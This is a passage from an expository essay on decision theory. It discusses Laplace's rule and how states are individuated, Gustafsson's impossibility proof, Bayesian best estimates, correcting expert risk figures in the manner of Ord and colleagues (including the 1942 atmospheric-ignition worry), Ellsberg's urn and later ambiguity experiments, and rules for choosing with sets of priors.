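Under Laplace's rule, the length of the list does matter. With one good state and one bad, accepting has an average utility of −450 and the person declines. Suppose that she now divides the good state into eleven according to the month in which W would arrive, and leaves the bad state whole. The average becomes

(11 × 100 − 1,000) / 12 = 100/12, or about 8.3

and she accepts. With ten good states, the average would have been exactly 0. She has learned nothing about the gamble, and each of the eleven states brings her the same outcome as before. With 999 good states and one bad, accepting averages 98.9, almost the full value of W.

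Someone selling the gamble could exploit this by dividing success into many possibilities and leaving failure as one. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this sensitivity the most influential objection to Laplace's rule and reports that Binmore considers it fatal. Why should a completely ignorant person treat the two halves of a divided state as two equally likely possibilities?

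### Gustafsson's impossibility proof

Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because every plausible rule depends on how the person lists the states. He starts from five conditions:

- Transitivity, as above.
- Expansion consistency, which is Milnor's row adjunction.
- Pairwise state symmetry: if only two acts are available, and they differ only in that two states have swapped outcomes, she is indifferent between them, provided she thinks neither state more probable than the other.
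- State-individuation invariance: splitting a state into two duplicates does not change her ranking.
- Strong dominance, the ordinary dominance principle, which requires the preferred act to be better in only some states and worse in none.

The proof uses acts A, B and C from the table above, with W and U in place of Gustafsson's utilities of 2 and 1.

1. Begin with two states. A yields W and then U, and B yields U and then W. By pairwise state symmetry, she is indifferent between A and B.
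2. Split the second state in two. A now yields W, U, U and B yields U, W, W. By state-individuation invariance, she is still indifferent.
3. Add C, which yields W, W, U. By expansion consistency, she is still indifferent between A and B.
4. Now consider B and C alone. They differ only in that states 1 and 3 have swapped outcomes, so by pairwise state symmetry she is indifferent between them.
5. Add A. By expansion consistency, she is still indifferent between B and C.
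6. By transitivity, she is indifferent between A and C.

But C is better than A in state 2 and equally good in the other states, so by strong dominance she must prefer C. The five conditions therefore contradict each other.

This closely resembles the argument for the Arrow-Hurwicz theorem, and Pettigrew noticed the same contradiction independently. The two results differ mainly in the kind of dominance they assume. Under weak dominance, she may be indifferent between A and C because C isn't better in *every* state, and her indifference is then a theorem about which outcomes matter. Her indifference is a contradiction under strong dominance, so one of the conditions must be dropped.

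Gustafsson thinks we should give up state-individuation invariance, since he finds the other four conditions compelling. If he is right, any acceptable rule will sometimes give different answers when the person splits a state, so this is not an objection to Laplace's rule in particular. Binmore could avoid the contradiction by keeping only weak dominance. He would then have to accept that replacing U with W in one of the three states, without making the outcome worse in the others, does not make an act any better. That seems worse than having to list the states carefully.

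Pairwise state symmetry may seem to assume equal probabilities from the start, but Gustafsson answers that maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also satisfy it. In this kind of choice, a person who follows one of those rules acts as if the two states were equally likely, but she need not act that way in other kinds.

Expansion consistency also has critics. Schwarz mentions the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. The extra apple changes what taking an apple means. Schwarz points out that the theorem holds whatever the person values, so we can apply it to someone who cares only about their immediate pleasure. That person wouldn't let an extra option change their ranking out of politeness, and the five conditions still conflict.

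### Outcomes that cannot occur in every state

Both proofs rely on acts that nobody has offered the person. They compare accepting, which yields W in the good state and U in the bad one, with an act that yields U in the good state and W in the bad one. Gustafsson acknowledges in a note that his proof assumes that the choices it describes exist. Sometimes it is hard to say what those choices would be. For example, if W is a recovery brought about by an operation, it is unclear what it would mean to get W in the state where the operation fails.

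Puppe and Schlag worked out what happens to the axioms when different states have different possible outcomes. They have in mind a firm whose possible payoffs in a recession are all lower than those in a boom. In their example, the bad state can yield only 0 or 1, and the good state only 10, 20 or 25.

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0 | 20 |
| Second plan | 1 | 10 |

Under maximin the firm chooses the second plan, giving up 10 in a boom to gain 1 in a recession. If it instead followed a rule of disregarding the bad state whenever there is a good one, and applying maximin to the good states alone, it would choose the first plan. Puppe and Schlag show that this rule satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Symmetry is the only one of those axioms that involves comparing outcomes across states, and it applies only if outcomes can be swapped between states. Here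 they cannot, because no payoff is possible in both states.

Another of their examples has the same structure as the gamble. One act pays 0 (U) in one state and 20 (W) in the other, a second act pays 1 (S) in both, and no other payoffs are possible. The two states share only the safe payoff, which is not enough for symmetry to constrain the choice, so preferring either act is consistent with all the axioms. If W is impossible in the bad state and U is impossible in the good one, a person can therefore accept every axiom behind maximin and still take the gamble.

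If the ranges overlap by more than a point, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies the axioms, provided one more is added. For example, an insurance policy might make it possible to end up somewhat better than S in the bad state. Puppe and Schlag's extra axiom is that mixing every act with the same sure outcome does not change the ranking. This lets them shrink all the payoffs into the shared range, where Milnor's proof works as before. Minimax regret also loses its justification when the ranges are separate. This is more surprising, because regret compares payoffs only within a state.

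A defender of the axioms can reply that the person only needs to imagine the missing acts, and that any side prize as good as W could replace it. This is a fair reply if she can compare such acts. But then the case for refusing the gamble depends partly on her preferences about options she will never have.

### What each rule gives up

Gustafsson lists which of the five conditions each of the main rules fails.

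| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and expansion consistency |
| Leximin | State-individuation invariance |
| Laplace | State-individuation invariance |

Some supporters of maximin are willing to give up strong dominance. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) distinguish rational choice, which seeks the best act, from cautious choice, which tries to avoid disaster. Two acts can be equally good at avoiding disaster even if one is better in other respects. With infinitely many states, maximin can rank two acts equally even when one is better in every state. Suppose a person names a whole number and nature names another. Her payoff rises with the amount by which her number exceeds nature's, and it approaches a fixed floor as nature's number grows. Naming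 a larger number is better in every state, but every number has the same floor, so maximin lets her name any of them. Mosquera and colleagues see nothing wrong with this. But a person who wants to avoid disaster can still take an improvement that doesn't lower the floor, and it is hard to see what she gains by being indifferent to it.

Those who give up state-individuation invariance keep strong dominance but must still choose among several rules. Maskin considered people who ignore any state in which all the acts have the same outcome. If they also accept strong dominance, symmetry and consistent ranking, they must follow Laplace's rule when the sizes of the utilities matter and their preferences are continuous. If only the ranking of outcomes matters, and it has enough distinct levels, they must follow either leximin or its optimistic mirror image. Adding weak pessimism leaves only leximin.

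Pettigrew's own rule, in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, orders an act's utilities from worst to best and gives a weight to every position, not just the two ends. The rule satisfies strong dominance if every weight is above zero, and it becomes Laplace's rule if the weights are equal. With eleven good states and one bad, the person accepts if the weight on the worst position is below 1/11, so someone more cautious than Laplace can still decline. But the rule does not specify the weights, so she has to choose a set for each number of states.

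She also needs a principle for listing the states. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them, where outcomes differ unless rationality requires indifference between them. He admits that this would probably make the number of states very large, since there is a possible bet on almost any way of dividing a state. Counting outcomes instead of states does not help, because it violates strong dominance. A and C can each lead to W or U, so giving each outcome a probability of one half would make A and C equally good.

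Schwarz suspects that following Gustafsson's principle would lead to terrible decisions. He imagines someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and must bet on whether the next one will be black. Possible bets distinguish between the many ways for a raven not to be black, so under the principle she would bet against black. Gustafsson could answer that a person with that much evidence already has probabilities and doesn't need Laplace's rule. Schwarz prefers a version that draws on work by the philosopher Roger White. In this version, she divides the states until her evidence is neutral between them, then gives each an equal probability. He thinks this version may well be acceptable, but he no longer regards it as a rule for deciding under ignorance, because it begins by giving her degrees of belief.

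## Should an unknown probability be replaced by a best estimate?

Every rule so far assumes that the person has no probability for the good state. Bayesians deny this. They hold that a probability is a degree of belief, and that she has some degree of belief in the good state even if she has never put a number on it. Ramsey worked out this view in 1926, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached it independently a few years later, and Savage built a complete decision theory on it. Bayesians are named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman whose theorem describes how to revise a probability given new evidence.

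If the Bayesians are right, nobody faces a decision under ignorance, and the person should form her best estimate of the chance of W, compare it with the break-even probability of 10/11, and act on the result.

### The sure-loss argument

Ramsey and de Finetti both measured belief by betting. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the good state occurs. The price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket shows her degree of belief that the good state will occur, so a price of $60 means a degree of belief of 0.6.

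Suppose she prices this ticket and one that pays $100 in the bad state at $60 each. A bookmaker can sell her both for $120. Exactly one will pay $100, so she loses $20 in either state. If she prices them at $40 each, the bookmaker can buy both from her for $80 and collect $100, so she loses $20 again. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two states must add up to 1. Similar sets of bets, which philosophers call Dutch books, guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break the other rules of probability.

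The argument doesn't favor any particular number, since prices of $1 and $99 for the two tickets are as safe as $50 and $50. The argument also assumes that she will buy and sell each ticket at the same price, which few professional traders would do. If she pays at most $30 for either ticket and sells neither for less than $70, no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss, and no one can infer a single degree of belief from her prices.

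### Savage's theorem

Savage derived probabilities from preferences among acts in general. His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy without knowing who will win (assuming his purchase doesn't affect the election).

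In the formal version, her preference between two acts does not depend on states in which both acts have the same outcome. Maximin violates this. Suppose the gamble has a third state in which she gets the same outcome whether she accepts or declines. If that outcome is worth 0, she declines under maximin, because the worst outcome of accepting is −1,000 and the worst outcome of declining is 0. If it is worth −10,000, both acts have the same worst outcome and she becomes indifferent, although the outcomes in the other two states have not changed.

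To find out which of two states she thinks is more likely, Savage would offer her a small prize and let her choose which state it depends on. If she would rather win the prize in the good state, she thinks that state is more likely. To turn this ordering into numerical probabilities, he assumed that she can divide the states very finely, for instance by including the results of a long series of coin tosses in their descriptions. She can then compare the good state with events of almost any probability.

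Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one utility scale apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. She therefore chooses as if she had numerical beliefs, though Savage did not assume that she has any.

One of Savage's axioms requires her to be able to compare any two acts, including many that nobody could ever offer her. A person who professes ignorance may well say that she can't, since she has no idea, for example, whether she would rather bet on the good state or on a coin. Savage's theorem gives her no reason to believe that she has a probability, because the axiom assumes that she can make such comparisons.

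### What the person has to judge

In practice, the Bayesian approach doesn't require the decision-maker to name the chance of W, the good state, only to judge whether it is above 10/11 (about 0.91). One way to do this is to imagine an urn with ten white balls and one black one, and ask whether she would rather win a small prize if W obtains or if she draws a white ball. If she prefers the draw, she thinks W is less likely than 10/11 and should decline the gamble. Someone whose estimates of W range from 20 to 70 per cent can answer without settling on one, because they are all below 10/11.

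She may also know more than she first thought. For example, if a stranger offers her the gamble and profits if she accepts, the stranger may know which state she is in, and the offer is then evidence against the good state.

A rough estimate is also enough to make use of evidence. The free test described earlier identifies the state correctly 99 times in 100. By Bayes' theorem, a "good" reading multiplies the odds on the good state by 99, and a "bad" reading divides them by 99. She needs odds of ten to one to accept. So she should accept after a "good" reading if her starting probability was above 10/109, or about 0.09, and decline after a "bad" reading unless her starting probability was above 0.999. People whose starting probabilities lie between these two figures will follow the test.

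The estimate matters more when the test is weak or absent, and when U is very bad. If U is −1,000,000, she has to judge whether the chance of W is above 0.9999, and few people can estimate a probability that precisely by intuition.

### Is a made-up probability worth anything?

Critics reply that a belief she invents to fill a gap is not evidence. Suppose she assigns a probability of one half to each of two lights in a sealed box being on, and also to heads on a coin she has tossed 10,000 times. Only the probability for the coin rests on anything she has observed. If she calculates an expected utility from a guess, the result is no better supported than the guess. The probabilities she gets by treating states as equally likely also depend on how she lists the states, as the previous section showed.

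Savage's axioms do not determine which estimate to use, because they require only that choices be consistent. Binmore gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. Her bets can satisfy the axioms even if she bases them on probabilities quite different from the wheel's actual frequencies.

Savage himself limited the theory to what he called small worlds and thought it "preposterous" to apply it everywhere. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the limit with two proverbs that Savage used. A person in a small world can always look before she leaps, but in a large world she has to cross some bridges when she comes to them.

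On Binmore's reading of Savage, a sensible person imagines each course that events might take, asks what she would believe after it, and adjusts these imagined beliefs until they are consistent. She has a starting probability only after she has done this. When evidence comes in, she just uses Bayes' theorem to recover the beliefs she already settled on, so that she doesn't have to remember them all. Savage revised his own preferences in a similar way after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of his choices were inconsistent.

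This is possible only if she can foresee everything she might learn. Nobody thinks Newton should have allowed for the possibility that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add up. Binmore concludes that when something happens that she had never considered, she may reasonably rethink her beliefs from scratch instead of updating them by Bayes' theorem. He still regards Bayesian decision theory as at least as good a modelling tool as any other, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to make every decision.

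The gamble may not be a small world even though its table has only two columns, because "bad state" may cover many ways of going wrong that she hasn't thought of. She can probably work through what she might learn if the gamble is a bet on an unfamiliar card game, but probably not if it is an untried technology.

Another objection is that a forced choice shows what she decides, not what she believes. She might decline because she puts the chance of W below 0.91, but under maximin she would decline even if she thought W almost certain. Under minimax regret, she would choose here as if the states were equally likely, even if she had never considered how likely they are. A Bayesian can answer that the inference depends on a whole pattern of preferences, as in Savage's theorem, and that if she followed maximin, her choices would reveal her rule as soon as the third state was introduced. This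 is a good answer to the objection about evidence, but it doesn't show that she ought to have Bayesian preferences.

### The case for estimating anyway

Schwarz doubts that anyone ever really decides under ignorance, meaning without any probabilities. He suspects that the idea goes back to von Neumann, who may have recognised only objective probabilities, which a person can fail to know. He still finds such decisions useful to study, because every rule for making them is terrible. This helps to explain why any minimally rational person must have probabilities, since she has no good way to decide without them.

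The obvious reply to Schwarz is that someone can need probabilities without having them, just as a lost walker can need a map without having one. His argument works better as advice. If every way of choosing without probabilities is bad, the person deciding should try to form some, and a rough opinion may be easier to get than a map. But he concedes that nobody has yet shown that all the rules for choosing without them are terrible. He also allows for vague probabilities, which may range from below 0.91 to above it. The person deciding would then have a rough estimate and still not know whether to accept.

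*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a more practical case for estimating, using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching, but they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and other experts may dispute the results. When doing nothing is just another option, they have nothing better to work with. This seems right for an engineer, whose judgement about a cold rubber seal is rough but based on knowledge of seals. The case for estimating is much weaker for someone who knows nothing relevant.

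### Correcting an estimate that may be wrong

Sometimes the person doesn't have to guess, because an expert has calculated the probability for her. She still has to decide how far to trust the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of a disaster *given that the expert's argument is sound*. If X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound, the probability she needs is

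P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so she gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe unlikely, and puts its chance in that case at one in 1,000 as well. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

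The correction can reverse a decision. Suppose W is worth 100, as before, but U is worth minus one billion. If the chance of U is one in a billion, the gamble has an expected utility of about 99 and she should accept. If the chance is one in a million, it is about −900 and she should decline.

At the original stakes, a much cruder doubt can have the same effect. Suppose her adviser calculates that the chance of W is 0.95, which is above the 0.909 she needs. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the adviser's reasoning is flawed, in which case she would put the chance of W at 0.5. Her corrected estimate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, just below the threshold.

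The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the particular case, or in the background theory. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though such errors can be fatal. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

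If the report's figure is one in a billion, doubts about the argument raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. Doubts about a figure very close to 1 lower it for the same reason. Doubts about a middling estimate could just as easily raise it as lower it.

The correction still allows some actions. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but we know of no way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two remote possibilities cancel. Having several independent arguments that an action is safe also helps, because the conclusion is in doubt only if all of them fail.

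Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take such reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original figure.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a case to show how much depends on this number.

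That article reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If a listener thought the argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster had a one in 1,000 chance if it was, the corrected chance of disaster would again be one in a million, because 10⁻⁴⁰ is too small to visibly change the total.

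Ord and colleagues work backwards from the harm instead. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, but they also had no evidence that the chance was higher. The correction reveals false precision, but the person deciding must still estimate a probability she may know almost nothing about.

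### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley faced a real choice of this kind. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. However, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his calculation relied on theory.

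Many accounts add that Compton set a limit of three in a million. The figure comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly less. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, and Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible".

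Horgan adds in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck printed. Compton's memoir came out in 1956, three years before the article. Salisbury CND (2025), a local anti-nuclear group, quotes passages from the memoir and from a later book by Ord. In these passages, which contain no number, Compton insists on a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea.

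There is good evidence that Compton took the danger seriously, but only Buck's article supports the threshold. The claim that someone calculated a probability just below it is weaker still. Teller and two colleagues set out the physics in a 1946 report without calculating a probability. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. To get a probability of ignition, someone would have had to estimate the chance that this comparison was wrong.

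Bethe's descriptions of the risk varied. Time quotes him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In his 1991 interview with Horgan, he called his first result "incredibly unlikely" and the later, more thorough one "incredibly impossible", and said he had been completely certain by the time of the test. In the notation above, "impossible" means that P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero. If Compton had really set a limit of three in a million, and had given the physicists' argument a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, he could have gone ahead only if he put the chance of ignition given a flaw below three in 1,000.

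He might reasonably have done so. The 1946 report deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain, so its conclusion would have held despite many possible mistakes. But physicists at the same laboratory seriously underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

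The 1946 report had called for more work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to take the missing measurements, though for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than Teller's group had assumed.

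## What if the probability is known only to lie in a range?

People who face a gamble can often rule out some probabilities but can't settle on one, as was the case for Hansson with the chance of rain. A Bayesian would tell them to settle on a best estimate anyway. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described some bets on which many careful people don't choose by a best estimate, and don't want to even after thinking it over.

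### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person may bet on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
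| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often bet on red when choosing between the first two rows, and the same people bet on black or yellow when choosing between the last two. Both times they take the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is exactly one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. If a person maximizes expected utility, betting on red over black means *r* > *b*. Betting on black or yellow over red or yellow means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. Neither inequality depends on the size of the prize, so changing the utilities doesn't remove the contradiction. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow.

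The classical rules for ignorance don't explain the choices either. Every bet has a best payoff of $100 and a worst of $0, so a person using maximin or the Hurwicz rule would be indifferent in every choice. A person using minimax regret would also be indifferent.

Knight had imagined a similar urn, with red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and thought anyone betting on it would have to treat the colors as equally likely. Ellsberg found that most people would rather draw from an urn they knew held 50 balls of each color. Many still preferred the known urn when it held only 49 winning balls.

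Ellsberg questioned people informally rather than in a controlled experiment, but some of them were leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed Savage's axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself broke them and, when Ellsberg last asked, wanted to stand by his choices.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the outcomes, their likelihoods, and how good their information about those likelihoods is. He called poor information about likelihoods ambiguity. It can come from having little evidence or from having plenty of evidence that conflicts. Preferring known odds to unknown ones, other things equal, is now called ambiguity aversion.

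### Do people always avoid unknown odds?

Hundreds of experiments have repeated versions of these bets. Most offered a moderate chance of winning money, as Ellsberg had. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the wider literature, suggests that people tend to avoid unknown odds when they have a moderate chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. People tend to seek unknown odds when they have a small chance of a gain or a moderate chance of a loss. The survey found mixed results on what causes these attitudes and whether they predict behavior outside the laboratory.

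In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested all four cases with one design and 501 participants. Each participant picked a color before hearing about the bets, so nobody could suspect the experimenters of rigging a bag against that color. They then chose between a bag of 100 chips with a known mix of colors and one with an unknown mix. Each participant faced only one kind of bet. Afterwards they went through a list of nine choices, which showed what known chance they considered as good as the unknown one.

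| Bet | Chose unknown odds (all) | Chose unknown odds (excluding neutral participants) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of gaining €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 10% chance of gaining €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |

Between 63 and 78 per cent of the participants, depending on the bet, gave answers consistent with not caring whether they knew the odds. When these participants are excluded, the survey's fourfold pattern reappears, though only 17 to 26 people remain in each row. The aversion was slight even in the classic case, where the median participant thought the unknown bag was as good as a known chance of 0.48. Some earlier studies had put that figure near 0.3. The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), likewise reports mostly indifference or a preference for unknown odds, except for moderate-chance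 gains.

A larger study gives more support for ambiguity aversion. In *Off the charts*, L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much less of it for losses.

The gamble with W and U combines a gain and a loss, and researchers have rarely studied such bets. Kocher and colleagues tested three. When participants had an even chance of winning or losing €10, only 34 per cent chose the unknown odds. When they had a 10 per cent chance of winning and would otherwise lose, 67 per cent did. But nobody could lose more than the €20 they had received at the start, so we can learn little from these results about how people treat an outcome they find unacceptable.

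These findings weaken one argument for ambiguity aversion, that thoughtful people reliably show it. If people disliked poor information about the odds in itself, they would dislike it just as much when betting on a long shot.

### Sets of priors

Decision theorists represent partial knowledge with a set of priors, which contains every probability assignment that the evidence allows. Similarly, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a result "likely", it means that the probability is between 66 and 100 per cent.

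*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) draws on work by Truman Bewley and Peter Walley that connects such sets to preferences. Suppose a person leaves some pairs of acts unranked, but the rankings she does make are transitive, respect dominance, and stay the same if she mixes both acts in equal proportion with a third. Then there is a unique closed and convex set of priors such that she ranks one act at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every prior in the set. With only two states, a convex set of priors is a range of probabilities for one of the states.

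Nehring takes the set of probabilities to describe the decision-maker's beliefs, including her hunches, so it is usually narrower than the hard data alone would make it. He admits that its exact boundaries are unnatural. Someone who can't say whether a chance is 0.8 or 0.9 may also be unable to say whether the lowest reasonable figure is 0.5 or 0.45. This imprecision often doesn't matter for the gamble, because several rules depend only on whether the range extends below the break-even probability of 10/11.

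Suppose she knows only that *p*, the chance of W, is between 0.5 and 0.99. The expected utility of accepting is 1,100*p* − 1,000, which ranges from −450 to 89. The utility of declining is 0 whatever the value of *p*.

### Rules for a range

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for maxmin expected utility, which statisticians call Γ-maximin. She works out the lowest expected utility of each act over all the priors and chooses the act for which it is highest:

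max over *a* of [ min over *p* in the set of EU(*a*, *p*) ]

The lowest figure is −450 for accepting and 0 for declining, so she declines. The rule would be the same as maximin if the range were 0 to 1, and the same as maximizing expected utility if the range contained a single probability.

A weighted version also counts the most favorable prior. If the worst prior gets weight α and the most favorable gets 1 − α, accepting scores −450α + 89(1 − α), which is above 0 only if α is below 89/539, or about 0.165. She therefore accepts only if she is very optimistic about the unknown part of the odds. This is the Hurwicz rule applied to expected utilities instead of outcomes, with α now the weight on the worst case.

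Her choices don't reveal which of these two rules she is using. If she puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst prior in the range 0.5 to 0.99, she will bet exactly like someone who follows maxmin with a range of about 0.70 to 0.79. Nehring cites a general result of this kind by Marciano Siniscalchi as a reason not to infer a person's beliefs directly from the priors in the formula.

Ellsberg proposed a different mixture, which combines the worst prior with her best estimate:

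score = ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility)

ρ is her confidence in the estimate. In the urn example, suppose $100 has a utility of 6 and her best estimate is that the colors are equally likely. If ρ is one quarter, the bets in the table score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which matches the choices people commonly make. In the gamble, accepting has an expected utility of 45 if her best estimate is 0.95. She accepts only if 45ρ − 450(1 − ρ) is positive, so ρ must be above about 0.91.

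Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg's cautious bettor answers that he would back his estimate if they were playing for pennies, but for important stakes he also wants to know how much he might expect to lose if it is badly wrong. Ellsberg noted that the rule favors the status quo, because people usually know more about the odds of carrying on as they are, though they may be deceiving themselves when they feel confident in those odds.

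The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a weaker requirement, E-admissibility, which permits any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. Accepting is best if the chance of W is 0.95 and declining is best if it is 0.8, so she may do either. Many people will find this unhelpful because she still has no basis for choosing between them.

Under Bewley's inertia rule, she keeps the status quo unless another act is better on every prior. Accepting the gamble is worse than S on some priors, so she declines. But if she had signed up yesterday and could now withdraw for free, she would keep the gamble, because withdrawing is also worse on some priors. She would need a payment worth more than 450 to take on the gamble, but she would give it up for a payment of just over 89.

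| Rule | Chance of W from 0.5 to 0.99 | Chance of W from 0.95 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Decline | Accept |
| Weighted version | Accept only if α < 0.165 | Accept |
| E-admissibility | Either | Accept |
| Inertia, starting from S | Decline | Accept |

If more evidence narrows the range to between 0.95 and 0.99, accepting has an expected value between 45 and 89, and the rules now agree. Unlike ordinary maximin, all of them allow evidence to change the decision even though U is still possible.

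### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for everything. His argument uses two bets on the same claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain.

The person gets the offers one after the other. She knows that both are coming, and she learns nothing about the claim in between. If she has a single probability, she will take at least one bet, because A has a positive expected value when the probability is below 0.6 and B does when it is above 0.4. (Assume here that her utility rises in step with money.)

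Suppose her probability for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she judges each bet in isolation, she refuses both bets under maxmin and under inertia, and she may refuse both under E-admissibility. She then gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Refusing both is not the best choice under any prior in her set.

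A person who follows maxmin can avoid this problem by looking ahead. Suppose she has already taken A. Refusing B would leave her with an expected value as low as −$5, while taking it would guarantee her $5, so she would take B. She can foresee this when she decides about A, so she takes A as well. A critic might object that her attitude to B now depends on a past decision that taught her nothing about the claim. This dependence seems reasonable to me because B is a gamble by itself but removes all the risk for someone who holds A.

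Looking ahead doesn't help her under inertia. For any given prior, adding B changes her expected value by the same amount whether or not she holds A, and on some priors that change is a loss. So if she took A, she would then refuse B and be left with a risky bet. Foreseeing this, she refuses A and then B. Under E-admissibility, she may refuse B whether or not she took A. To be sure of not refusing both, a person who uses either rule has to choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. Both rules exclude the plan of refusing both bets, because taking both has a higher expected value than taking neither on every prior.

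Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and that a person with a range of probabilities can choose sensibly without them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also disputes the principle of sequential choice behind Elga's argument. A range of probabilities still makes a difference when only one bet is on offer, even if an opponent could say that careful planning over a sequence of bets removes its effect. Someone who will never be offered bet B can still decline bet A under maxmin, and Elga's example gives her no reason to regret it.

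### Paying not to be told

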